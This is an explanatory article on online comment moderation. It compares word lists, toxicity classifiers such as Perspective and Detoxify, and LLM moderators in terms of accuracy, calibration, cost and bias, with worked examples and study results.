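# Toxicity classifiers and word lists in online moderation: accuracy, bias and human review

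## What are word lists and toxicity classifiers?

Word lists and toxicity classifiers are software that websites use to pick out abusive comments without having a person read every one. A word list, or blocklist, is a fixed set of banned words or patterns. If a comment contains one, the site blocks the comment or holds it for a moderator. A toxicity classifier is a statistical model trained on comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It gives each new comment a score for how likely a reader is to find it abusive. Newspapers, forums, games and streaming sites use one or the other, and often both.

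Sites use these tools mostly because they receive more comments than moderators can read. In early 2017, a team at the New York Times was reading an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, and the paper could open only about 10 percent of its articles to comments. Sites first used word lists to handle the volume, then added classifiers during the 2010s. Some now also use an LLM moderator, a large language model that is given the site's written policy and a comment and judges whether the comment breaks the policy.

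### How a word list works

Discourse, a program that runs online forums, has a fairly typical word list. An administrator enters up to 2,000 words or phrases for each action the software can take when a post contains a match. According to Discourse's *Watched Words Reference Guide*, the main actions are refusing the post and showing its writer an error message, blacking out the word, hiding the post until staff approve it, and publishing the post but adding it to the moderators' queue.

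What a word list catches depends on how the software matches its entries. Exact matching looks for the entry as a whole word, with a space or punctuation mark on either side, so the entry "ass" matches "ass" but not "passkey". Substring matching looks for the same letters anywhere in the text, so it matches both. Discourse matches whole words unless the administrator puts asterisks around an entry. This default works in English but fails in Chinese and Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. One forum owner reported that the entry "test" did nothing when the word stood directly between two Chinese characters. He or she was advised to add the asterisks, which would also make the entry match longer words that contain "test".

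Patterns, which programmers call regular expressions, let one entry cover many spellings. *Discourse Regexes (Watched Words)* gives an example for the harmless word "thread". The pattern "(t|7)hr(3|e)(4|a)d" matches a t or a 7, then "hr", then a 3 or an e, then a 4 or an a, then a d. It catches "thr3ad", "7hread" and "thr34d" as well as "thread". It also catches "unthreading" unless the administrator adds a word-boundary marker at each end.

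Writing such a pattern for every entry is tedious, so some filters convert the comment to a standard spelling before comparing it with the list. A filter might turn capitals into small letters, swap digits for the letters they resemble, delete stray punctuation and collapse repeated letters, so that "1D.i.0.0.t" becomes "idiot". Collapsing repeated letters can also cause errors, since it turns "ass" into "as". The filter in Built In's *Facebook FAIL* sets its matching rules entry by entry. Some entries match inside longer words, subject to safety checks. Others match only when they stand alone, though still with repeated or replaced characters. Acronyms, numbers and some short words match only exactly as written.

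Ordinary users rarely think of every variant of a word, so the research system in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) generates plurals and verb tenses automatically. It also lets users attach exceptions to a rule.

### Wrongful blocks and misses

A word list can block an acceptable comment or let an abusive one through. The standard example of a wrongful block comes from 1996, when the internet provider AOL stopped residents of Scunthorpe, a town in northern England, from opening accounts. AOL's filter matched substrings, and the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Tedium (2016) recounts that customer support told one resident the town was now spelled "Sconthorpe" for sign-in purposes. A spokeswoman told the local paper that AOL had renamed the town "in order not to cause offense" and that technicians were working to remove the block.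 Programmers have called this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem ever since.

Filters still block harmless words that contain a banned string. In May 2020, when the British prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings had dominated the political news for almost a week, Twitter's anti-pornography filter kept his surname out of its list of trending topics. Misspellings such as "#cummnings" trended instead, according to a Guardian story reproduced in Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*. Wildcards, which stand for any run of characters, produce stranger errors. A Discourse user who posts as ppcole had entered a swear word with an asterisk in place of its vowel. The software treated the asterisk as a wildcard and matched "Federal-black", which begins with f and ends with ck.

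Missed insults are harder to fix than false matches. The comment "This forum was better before you learned to type" is plainly an insult, but it contains no word that anyone would put on a list. Adding "forum" or "type" would block many harmless comments. An administrator can use broader patterns to catch disguised spellings, although these also block more harmless words like "Scunthorpe". No matching rule can catch an insult made entirely of ordinary words.

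Word filters take work to maintain, even when abuse contains words they can match. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), an interview study of people who face abuse about disability online, found that few participants had used word filters. One creator described constantly adding new variations. Another filtered keywords from a comment that a pornographic account kept posting, but the comments kept coming. A third used a preset filter on the streaming site Twitch and found that it removed words he did not consider offensive. These few experiences show that filters can miss unwanted comments and remove words the user finds acceptable, but not how often either happens.

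### What lists do well

Word lists have lasted because comparing a comment with a few thousand strings takes very little computing power, and because a site can start using a list without labelled comments or a trained model.

A list is also easy to inspect. When it blocks something, a moderator can find the entry responsible. Microsoft's moderation service, for example, returns the matching term and its position in the text. Discourse has a button that tests a phrase against the list, although ppcole noted that the test had not caught the "Federal-black" match. A classifier's score can't be traced to a specific line in this way.

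Word lists are quick to update. A moderator can add a new insult as soon as it starts spreading, and in Microsoft's service the change usually takes effect within five minutes. Getting a classifier to recognise the same word means collecting and labelling examples and then retraining the model, which in most cases only the vendor can do.

Each community can set its own word list. Discourse ships no default list because "every community has different needs", according to a reply in *Community Guidelines & Abusive Content Moderation Support*. A breast-cancer support forum has to allow words that a school chat room may want to hold for review.

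### Toxicity, offensive language and hate speech

Unlike an administrator building a word list, a classifier's developers have to define abuse, because the people who label the training comments (the raters) need to know what to look for. The most influential definition came from Jigsaw, a unit of Google that built the classifier Perspective. Jigsaw uses the term toxicity. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017) recorded the definition at the launch, under which a comment is toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave the discussion.

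Two neighbouring terms cause confusion. Offensive language, for which researchers have no single agreed definition, usually means crude or insulting wording, swear words and slurs above all, whatever the writer is doing with it. Hate speech is an attack on people for a characteristic such as race, religion, gender or disability, and is narrower than toxicity. Three comments pull the terms apart:

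- "I f***ing love you, man" contains offensive language. It is neither toxic nor hate speech.
- "Nobody here has ever learned anything from you, so do us a favour and log off" is toxic. It contains no offensive word, and it does not attack anyone for belonging to a group.
- "People of that faith should not be allowed to teach children" is hate speech, and toxic too, in wording polite enough for a letter to a newspaper.

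A word list checks only for offensive language, so it would block the first comment and allow the other two. Classifiers are supposed to do better, but Discourse's instructions for a Perspective plugin include an example similar to the first comment, which the standard model flagged at the default settings.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, criticize Jigsaw's definition because whether a comment drives people away depends on the reader. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so evidently some readers stay because of the hostility. The raters also worked from a looser definition. Their instructions, quoted in Rieder and Skop's *The fabrics of machine moderation* (2021), covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make someone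 leave, so rudeness alone was enough. The concept can still be useful to a newspaper that wants fewer rude comments, but these problems matter more when someone uses a toxicity score to measure something else. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and found that research on hate speech or political incivility repeatedly relied on the toxicity score without mentioning the mismatch.

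### Scores, thresholds and the basic measures

A classifier returns a score, which in Perspective's case is a number between 0 and 1. Rieder and Skop stress that this number is the likelihood that a reader will perceive the comment as toxic, not a measure of how severe the comment is. A mild but unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

To act on the score, someone must choose a threshold, the score at or above which the site flags a comment. A site can use different thresholds for different actions. Discourse's instructions for the Perspective plugin suggest about 0.85 for asking writers whether they really want to post, and 0.9 or more for sending a published post to moderators, because Discourse considers a needless report worse than a needless warning.

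To find out how well a threshold works, a tester compares the software's flags with human judgement. Suppose people read 100 comments and find 20 abusive, and the software flags 25.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Acceptable | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Recall, the share of abusive comments that the system flags, is 15 of 20, or 75 percent. Precision, the share of flagged comments that are abusive, is 15 of 25, or 60 percent. The false positive rate, the share of acceptable comments that the system flags, is 10 of 80, or 12.5 percent.

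People often confuse precision with the false positive rate because the same ten wrongful flags lower precision and raise the false positive rate. A moderator working through the queue cares about precision, because two in every five comments there are acceptable. The false positive rate is the chance that an acceptable comment gets flagged, here one in eight, which matters to the person who wrote it.

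Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more abuse. If the software flags only 10 of the abusive comments and 2 of the acceptable ones at a higher threshold, precision rises to 83 percent and the false positive rate falls to 2.5 percent, but recall drops to 50 percent, so half the abuse gets through. The same table works for a word list, but a list has no threshold to adjust because a comment either matches or doesn't. Its results can be changed only by changing the entries or the matching rule.

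### From Wikipedia to Perspective

Researchers were training models to detect harassment by 2009. According to Rieder and Skop, Jigsaw's project began after its staff met women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. SiliconANGLE's *Google subsidiary Jigsaw uses machine learning to fight online harassment* (2016) reported that by September 2016 Jigsaw's president, Jared Cohen, claimed its tool could recognise abusive language far more accurately than keyword filters.

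The first substantial public evidence came from a collaboration with the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) paid crowd-workers to label 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, with at least ten people judging whether each comment contained a personal attack. They trained a classifier on those labels, and it predicted other workers' judgements about as well as the pooled answers of three workers did. They could then run it on all 63 million comments in the archive, which would have been too expensive to label by hand.

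Jigsaw launched Perspective on 23 February 2017 as a web service, or API. A site sends in the text of a comment and gets a score back. The New York Times, Wikipedia, the Guardian and the Economist were the early testers. Sites decided how to use the score. They could sort a moderator's queue by it, show it to writers as they typed, or let readers hide comments that scored above a level they chose.

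In *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*, Roberts (2017) tried a few phrases on the tool the day it launched. Familiar slurs scored high. "Nice work, libtard", which contains a newer political insult, scored 4 percent, while the harmless "life's a bitch" scored very high. A few phrases tried on a first version can't establish how accurate the tool was. But although it didn't use a word list, these errors resemble those of one, which misses insults that aren't listed and flags harmless uses of words that are.

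Use of Perspective nevertheless grew quickly. In February 2021, Jigsaw announced that it was processing 500 million requests a day (Jigsaw, 2021). The Times used it to decide which comments its moderators should see first, and the commenting system Coral used it to warn writers before they posted. The gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings and bans based on its scores, which users could appeal to a human moderator. Perspective was free and eventually covered 18 languages, and Hartmann and colleagues count these among the reasons it also became the default tool for academic researchers.

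Jigsaw is closing the service, which runs until 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". It is not offering help with migration.

### What is replacing Perspective

Perspective's users seem to be moving to general-purpose large language models (LLMs), though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. When a forum owner asked on the Discourse plugin's page whether to switch to an LLM, Falco (2026), in *Discourse Google Perspective API*, replied for the company that they should use Discourse's AI and automation features. An earlier reply in the thread said that Discourse's customers were already doing so, because an LLM could do everything the plugin did and also adapt to each community. One forum owner had found Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 inadequate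 and still depended on Perspective, and was told that this model was several versions out of date.

Hartmann and colleagues list more direct substitutes and find problems with each. Detoxify, an open-source classifier trained on Jigsaw's public datasets, carries over Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers seven languages. OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts text into thirteen fixed categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whose weights anyone can download, take a written policy as part of the input, so whoever writes the policy defines abuse. Hartmann and colleagues judge these tools mainly as research instruments, for which a silent change of model is a serious fault, but a forum that only wants its worst comments held for review can probably accept such a change.

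Word lists have remained in use through each of these changes. Microsoft's service runs AI classifiers for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, and lets customers add up to 10,000 terms of their own. Customers can also set it to skip the classifiers when a comment matches a listed term. Discourse offers AI triage alongside its watched words. Twitch lets streamers keep a personal blocklist alongside its machine-learning filter, as *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) describes.

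YouTube gives creators a list of blocked words and a sensitivity setting for inappropriate comments. In *Promptimizer* (2025), researchers gave creators Puffin, a tool for writing their own LLM filters, and the filters they wrote show fairly well what a word list misses. A man whose channel covers natural disasters made one for people who push agendas or conspiracy theories, because in his experience YouTube's tools caught only "basic common negative comments". Another creator made a filter for sarcasm.

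## How does a classifier turn a comment into a score?

To build a toxicity classifier, developers collect comments, pay people to label them, split the text into pieces and fit a weight to each piece. The classifier then combines the weights of the pieces in a new comment into a score, which the site compares with its threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues published every step for their Wikipedia classifier, and readers can work through its simplest version by hand.

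### Collecting and labelling comments

Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in only 0.9 percent of a random sample of Wikipedia comments. To get more examples, they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five from around the time of each block. About 17 percent of these were attacks, which brought the share in the combined set to 11.7 percent, more than ten times the share on the site itself.

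Raters had to pass a ten-question test before they started, and about one in ten of their later questions was also a test. The researchers removed anyone who scored below 70 percent on these. Raters could mark a comment as only quoting an attack, but the researchers didn't use this label, so a comment that reported someone else's insult apparently counted as an attack.

The ten or more people who labelled a comment often disagreed. If seven of ten raters called a comment an attack, developers can label it 1, following the majority, or 0.7, the share of raters who called it an attack. A model trained on majority labels estimates the probability that most raters would call a comment an attack, while a model trained on shares estimates the fraction of raters who would.

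Wulczyn and colleagues trained classifiers on majority labels and on the share of raters who called each comment an attack. Shares gave better results, even when the task was to predict the majority's verdict. They suggest this is probably because a comment that all ten raters call an attack differs from one that only six do, yet both get the same majority label. Jigsaw also used shares for Perspective. According to ModsysML's *Google*, which reproduces notes from Perspective's documentation, three to ten raters labelled each comment. For languages with little forum data, Jigsaw used machine translations of labelled English comments.

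### From words to a score

The Wikipedia classifier's only input is the text of the comment. Wulczyn and colleagues left out the writer's history and the rest of the discussion, partly so that anyone could explore the model's strengths and weaknesses by typing in examples.

In its simplest form the classifier uses logistic regression. The software splits the comment into words, looks up a weight for each one, and adds the weights to a constant. It then converts the total, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

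score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Positive totals give higher scores and negative totals lower ones.

In this invented example, the constant is −3, the weights are 2.5 for "idiot", 0.8 for "you" and 2.6 for "cage", and every other word has a weight of 0. A comment with none of the three words scores 0.05. The table compares the classifier, using a threshold of 0.5, with a word list that bans "idiot" on four other comments.

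| Comment | Total | Score | Classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You are an idiot | −3 + 0.8 + 2.5 = 0.3 | 0.57 | Flags | Blocks |
| I called myself an idiot | −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 | Allows | Blocks |
| People like you belong in a cage | −3 + 0.8 + 2.6 = 0.4 | 0.60 | Flags | Allows |
| The parrot is in a cage | −3 + 2.6 = −0.4 | 0.40 | Allows | Allows |

The list blocks a harmless remark and misses the abusive comment about the cage. Adding "cage" to the list would catch that comment but also block the harmless one about the parrot. The classifier gets all four right because no single word is enough to cross the threshold, and a comment containing "idiot" or "cage" crosses it only if it also contains "you".

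It's easy to find comments that these weights score wrongly. "Do you keep your parrot in a cage?" contains "you" and "cage", so it scores 0.60, the same as the comment about people. "You are not an idiot" scores 0.57. "You are an idi0t" scores only 0.10 because the software has no weight for "idi0t".

### Where the weights come from

Fitting software sets the weights, and it can start with every weight at zero. It scores a training comment, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the weight of each word in the comment in proportion to the gap. Suppose nine of ten raters called "You are an idiot" an attack, so its label is 0.9, and the current weights give it 0.57. The score is 0.33 too low, so the weights of all four words rise a little. "Are" and "an" also occur in thousands of harmless comments, which push their weights back down. "Idiot" appears in far fewer, so its weight keeps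 most of the increase.

The software repeats this over the whole training set, looking for the weights that make the total error as small as possible. Wulczyn and colleagues measured the error with a formula called cross-entropy. For a comment with label y and score p, it is

error = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. If every rater called a comment an attack, a score of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a score of 0.1 costs 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive. If seven of ten did, the error is smallest at a score of exactly 0.7.

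Some weights are negative. "Thank" was an important feature of the Wikipedia classifier, presumably because people seldom thank someone they are attacking. Training can also give a high weight to an inoffensive word that is common in abusive comments, such as the name of a group that people often insult.

The last step is to choose a threshold, the score at which a comment is flagged. Wulczyn and colleagues used 0.425 because, in a random sample, it produced as many wrongful flags as missed attacks, so the number of flagged comments matched the number of attacks. Precision and recall were both 63 percent at that threshold. Others use higher thresholds. The default in Coral's commenting software was a Perspective score of 0.8, according to its *Toxic Comments*, and *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual range in research at 0.5 to 0.7.

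### Character sequences

Wulczyn and colleagues also tried splitting comments into sequences of one to five characters instead of words, which helps with misspellings. A word-based model treats "idiooot" as a new word, but a character-based model can give separate weights to "idi", "dio" and "idio", which also occur in "idiot".

The researchers compared the versions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless comment. Guessing gives 50 percent. With majority labels, logistic regression reached 94.6 percent on words and 96.2 percent on character sequences. The best version, a small neural network trained on character sequences and the share of raters who called each comment an attack, reached 96.6 percent. The researchers suspected that character sequences did better because they handle odd spellings, since people often misspell the expletives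 in personal attacks.

A character-based model still adds up weights and mostly ignores their order. It can detect a short phrase, but it can't reliably distinguish a comment about a cage for a parrot from one about a cage for people.

### Transformers

Most toxicity classifiers since about 2020 have used a transformer, a kind of neural network that handles context much better than word counts do. The transformer turns each piece of the comment into a list of numbers, then revises each list, layer by layer, using the lists for the other pieces. After a few layers, the numbers for "cage" in "The parrot is in a cage" differ from those for the same word in "People like you belong in a cage". The final step is usually still logistic regression, with the transformer's numbers in place of word counts.

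Developers train a transformer in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to fill in missing parts of ordinary text, which requires no labels. In fine-tuning, developers adjust it on comments that raters have labelled. Because the model has already learned much about which words occur together, fine-tuning only has to connect those patterns to abuse.

Perspective moved in stages to a single multilingual model. It originally used separate models for different languages, which performed poorly on comments that mixed two. In December 2021 Jigsaw added ten languages, all served by a single model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how that model works.

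Most transformers split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, so a disguised spelling can break into fragments that carry little of the word's meaning. Jigsaw's model instead takes in bytes, the units in which computers store text. An unaccented letter is one byte and an emoji is typically four. At each position, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes for usefulness and blends them according to those scores. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the sequence and speeds up the remaining computation. In effect, the model learns how to split text, and a site doesn't have to specify the language.

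Jigsaw pretrained the model on an equal mix of web pages and 4.6 billion comments and messages, many of which sites had sent to Perspective for scoring. It hid stretches of about 20 bytes in this text and trained the model to restore them. It then fine-tuned the model on 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. The finished model gives a comment separate scores for toxicity and for each narrower attribute, such as insult or threat.

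Across twelve languages, the new model's average AUC was 91.9 percent, compared with 84.0 percent for a conventional multilingual transformer that Jigsaw had tailored to comments. The conventional model was slightly better in English, at 98.2 percent to 97.7 percent, so the gain came from the other languages. On comments that mixed languages, the new model scored 90.2 percent and the existing Perspective service scored 71.6 percent, although some of those comments were in languages the existing service didn't support.

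Perspective scored each comment without using its context. A developer could send the article or the preceding comment along with the text, but ModsysML notes that this did not change the score. The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a comment, so an insult after that point would have had no effect. Hartmann and colleagues report that this limit was missing from the service's documentation.

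Detoxify is built from more standard parts. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* lists them as BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R, all widely used general-purpose transformers. Unitary, a content-moderation company, fine-tuned one on the labelled data from each of Jigsaw's three public competitions after finding that nobody had published the trained models, as its team explained in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*. The first dataset has about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and the second about 2 million from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017, according to Jigsaw's *Research*. The third competition combined the two datasets, and entrants had to build a model that worked in several languages.

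A transformer can use context, but it learns to do so only as far as this helps it predict the labels in its training data. Detoxify's documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, warns that swearing is likely to score as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Detoxify can therefore mistake friendly swearing for toxicity, as word lists do, even though it has far more information available.

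### LLM moderators

In every system described so far, raters' labels determine what counts as abuse. If a knitting forum wants to ban party politics, neither Perspective nor Detoxify can help, because raters didn't label comments for party politics. An LLM moderator can help, because the forum's policy is included with the comment in the prompt, the text the model responds to.

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. If the prompt asks for a "yes" or "no" answer on whether a comment is toxic, the software can use the probability of "yes" as the score and apply a threshold to it.

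Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma also take a policy in the prompt. According to *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), developers built these guard models to check what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots reply, so a forum that runs them on its members' comments is using them for a new purpose. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is often listed with them, but it is closer to Perspective because its categories are fixed.

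A newer design, the "System One" model, tries to combine the two approaches. It takes written instructions, like an LLM, but returns a choice or a probability directly instead of generating text. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two of these models, Jev and Laya.

One test used pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, one of which broke a community rule. For each comment, the model had to name the broken rule or answer "none", so always answering "none" would be right half the time. Jev, given the written rules, got 48.4 percent right. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model that Mazzoni and Failla include for reference, got 55 percent from the comment alone and 57.7 percent with the surrounding discussion. Applying many community rules evidently requires knowledge that their short written versions leave out.

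Past decisions provided some of the missing information. When Mazzoni and Failla added the five most similar comments that moderators had already ruled on, Jev's result rose to 53.6 percent. In a separate test on Facebook's hate speech policy, which has 41 categories, it rose from 29.4 to 51.6 percent. Laya improved less, and its result got slightly worse on one set of Reddit communities, so the method doesn't work equally well with every model.

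The newer design also does not always beat an ordinary classifier at detecting abuse. On 14,046 tweets labelled as offensive or inoffensive, Detoxify's multilingual version was right 81 percent of the time and Jev 74 percent. On posts from another dataset, Jev was right 66 percent of the time and Detoxify at most 60 percent. If a site's definition of abuse is close to the one used to label Detoxify's training data, a written policy may add little.

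### Cost, delay and changing the rules

The amount of computing needed for a score depends largely on the number of parameters, the fitted numbers inside the model. Jigsaw deployed a model with 268 million and also tested one with 102 million. Some models of this size need no special hardware. Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer* describes Celadon, a 144-million-parameter classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. (Celadon rates severity from 0 to 3 in each category, which Perspective's score doesn't attempt.)

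Even a small LLM is much larger than Perspective's deployed model. Qwen3-VL 8B, another of the models in Mazzoni and Failla's comparison, has about 8 billion parameters, some 30 times as many. An LLM moderator also has to process the policy with each comment. If the policy is 1,000 words and the comment is 50, most of the computing goes into the policy, unless the system can store that work between requests.

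Jigsaw's deployed model typically took about 200 milliseconds to return a score. The smaller model took 45 milliseconds in a load test, while handling 1,000 requests a second on one of Google's specialised chips. At that rate, six chips could have handled the average load of the 500 million requests a day that Perspective reported in 2021. An LLM that writes out its reasons takes longer because it has to run again for each new piece of text it produces. The delay hardly matters if a moderator opens the queue an hour later, but a few seconds is too long in a live chat or when a site warns people as they type.

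| | Computing needed | Delay | How a site changes the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Very little | Negligible | Edits an entry |
| Logistic regression | Little | Very short | Labels comments and refits the weights |
| Transformer classifier | Moderate; small ones run on an ordinary processor | 45 to 200 milliseconds for Perspective's | Labels comments and fine-tunes again, or asks the vendor to |
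| LLM moderator | Much more, for each comment | Longer, and rises with the length of the policy and the answer | Rewrites the policy |

An LLM moderator is almost as easy to change as a word list, since rewriting its policy takes minutes. The effects are harder to predict, because rewording one sentence of the policy can change decisions on comments unrelated to the edit, whereas a new list entry affects only the comments that match it. A careful site will test the new wording on past comments before using it.

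For many sites, an LLM's computing time is probably a smaller obstacle than it sounds. A newspaper that gets 11,000 comments a day, as the New York Times did in 2017, could spend two seconds on each and finish in just over six hours on a single machine. A platform with hundreds of millions of posts a day has a much stronger reason to run a small classifier first and use the LLM only for doubtful cases.

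### Why a score of 0.8 need not mean an 80 percent chance

According to Perspective's documentation, as reproduced by ModsysML, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. A classifier is called calibrated if its scores match the actual share of toxic comments, so that 80 percent of the comments it scores at 0.8 are toxic. Perspective's scores can't be read this way on most sites, largely because toxic comments are much rarer there than in the data Jigsaw used to set the scale.

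According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic. If the scores are perfectly calibrated on that set, four in five comments scoring about 0.8 are toxic. Since the set contains equal numbers of both, a toxic comment must be four times as likely as a non-toxic one to get that score. For example, 4 percent of toxic comments might get it, and 1 percent of non-toxic ones.

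Now take a forum where 100 of every 1,000 comments are toxic. About 4 of the 100 toxic comments will score 0.8, and so will about 9 of the 900 others. A comment with that score is toxic in 4 cases out of 13, or 31 percent. If only 10 in 1,000 comments are toxic, as on Wikipedia, the figure falls to about 4 percent. In general, for a score s on a site where a share t of comments is toxic,

odds that the comment is toxic = s/(1 − s) × t/(1 − t)

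The formula assumes that the forum's toxic and harmless comments otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's set, which may not be true. The only way to know what a score means on a given site is therefore to have people label some of its comments.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, compared Perspective scores with human judgements of tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They took 50 tweets from each of twenty score bands, so that high and low scores were equally represented, and had five trained people judge each tweet without seeing its score. A Perspective score of about 0.7 corresponded to only about a 20 percent probability that a tweet was toxic.

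Perspective nevertheless ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 90 percent. A moderator who sorts a queue by score and starts at the top needs only the ranking. A site that picks its threshold by checking what gets flagged can also ignore the score's literal meaning.

Calibration matters when someone treats scores as probabilities, such as by adding them up to estimate how much abuse a politician receives. Fifty tweets that each have a 20 percent chance of being toxic should include about ten toxic ones. If Perspective scores each of those tweets at 0.7, adding the scores gives an estimate of 35. Counting only the tweets above a threshold avoids this error but makes the result depend heavily on the threshold. The count of toxic tweets sent to one candidate, Ivan Lewis, was two at a threshold of 0.8 and ten at 0.7.

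As Vidgen and colleagues understand it, Jigsaw normalised the scores mainly so that 0.8 would remain a useful cut-off when it updated the model. But scores for some kinds of text still shifted between versions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a set of sentence openings, used to test language models, that researchers rescored with a later version of Perspective. The number that counted as toxic fell by 49 percent.

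Newer models have the problem too. Jev gives a confidence score with each decision, and Mazzoni and Failla checked the decisions where that score was 0.8 or higher. Jev was right in 94 percent of these cases on posts from the social network Bluesky but only 68 percent on the Reddit rules, where its confidence was therefore too high.

Recalibration corrects raw scores by fitting a curve that converts them into the probabilities people's labels support. A common method, isotonic regression, fits a series of steps that never go down as the score rises. Vidgen and colleagues preferred a smooth curve that also shows how uncertain each estimate is, and tested it on tweets they had not used to fit it. The average squared difference between score and label fell from 0.25 to 0.06. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because few of the tweets were toxic and scoring every tweet zero would also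 have given a figure well below 0.25. Most of the improvement must have come from lowering scores that were far too high. Recalibration did not change how the tweets ranked, so it made Perspective no better at telling toxic tweets from harmless ones.

Fitting a calibration curve takes fairly few labelled examples. Vidgen and colleagues used 1,000 tweets, and by that point extra labels were adding little precision. But a curve is valid only for text like the sample used to fit it. Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective gave German tweets higher scores than English translations of the same tweets, so a site that publishes in both languages would need a separate curve for each.

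## Do classifiers catch abuse that word lists miss?

Classifiers catch some abuse that word lists miss, but how much they catch depends heavily on whether the abuse resembles the comments in their training data. In one comparison on news comments, the classifier Perspective found slightly less abuse than a commercial word list, but far fewer of its flags were wrong.

Word lists miss abuse that disguises the spelling of a listed word, uses a slur too new or obscure to be on the list, or uses a harmless word as code. They also miss implicit abuse, which conveys hostility through stereotype or insinuation, without slurs or swearing.

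### Lists and classifiers on the same comments

The share of abuse that a word list catches depends on how much of the abuse is openly worded. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) combined a list of 1,532 slurs with one of 298 swear words and compared its matches with human labels in three datasets. In AbuseEval, the first dataset, 2,163 of the 2,927 abusive posts contained none of the words, so the combined list caught 26 percent of the abuse. It also matched 583 posts that raters considered normal. In the second dataset, it matched 54 percent of the hate speech.

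In the third dataset it matched 98 percent, but only because the researchers had used a word list to find the tweets. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, sampled about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three people labelled each tweet. A majority of raters called only 5 percent of the tweets hate speech, and all of them agreed on that label for just 1.3 percent. About three quarters were offensive but not hateful. Others were innocuous and matched because the list included words like "bird" and "charlie".

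Davidson and colleagues then trained a logistic regression classifier on the labels. It found 61 percent of the hate speech, and 44 percent of the tweets it flagged as hateful were hate speech. A moderator using it would have read about 2,000 tweets to find some 870 hateful ones. With the list alone, the moderator would have read all 24,800 to find about 1,400. These figures probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the final version was tested on the same tweets it was fitted to. Since every tweet contained a listed term, the experiment could show that a classifier improves on a list's precision, but not whether it finds hate speech that the list missed.

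In *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023) compared Cleanspeak, a commercial filter that matches keywords and patterns, with the classifiers Perspective and Detoxify. They tested all three on labelled chat from three games and on news comments from Civil Comments. Perspective's threshold was 0.7. Each cell gives recall, then precision, in percent.

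| | Cleanspeak (word list) | Perspective | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Six Siege chat | 29 / 67 | 24 / 75 | 30 / 63 |
| For Honor chat | 39 / 66 | 38 / 73 | 50 / 66 |
| DOTA 2 chat | 3 / 29 | 1 / 11 | 3 / 27 |
| News comments | 68 / 25 | 61 / 84 | 76 / 70 |

On news comments, three quarters of the list's flags were wrong, compared with about one in six of Perspective's. Detoxify beat the list on both measures there, but its developers had trained it on comments from the same source. On game chat, the classifiers had little advantage. Detoxify found noticeably more abuse than the list in only one game, and all three systems missed nearly all the abuse in DOTA 2. The Rainbow Six Siege figures somewhat understate how well the classifiers detect abuse, because more than a third of the lines labelled toxic were spam, which a toxicity score isn't meant to detect. In For Honor, spam made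 up only about a tenth of the toxic lines, but Perspective still found no more of them than the list did.

Yang and colleagues also trained their own model, ToxBuster, on chat from each game, and gave it the earlier lines of the conversation as context. They report precision and recall of 83 to 86 percent on game chat, but these averages include the harmless lines, so a model that labelled every For Honor line harmless would still have an average recall of 79 percent. More usefully, they report that ToxBuster, when set to a precision of 90 percent, flagged 82 percent of the players whom others had reported for their chat.

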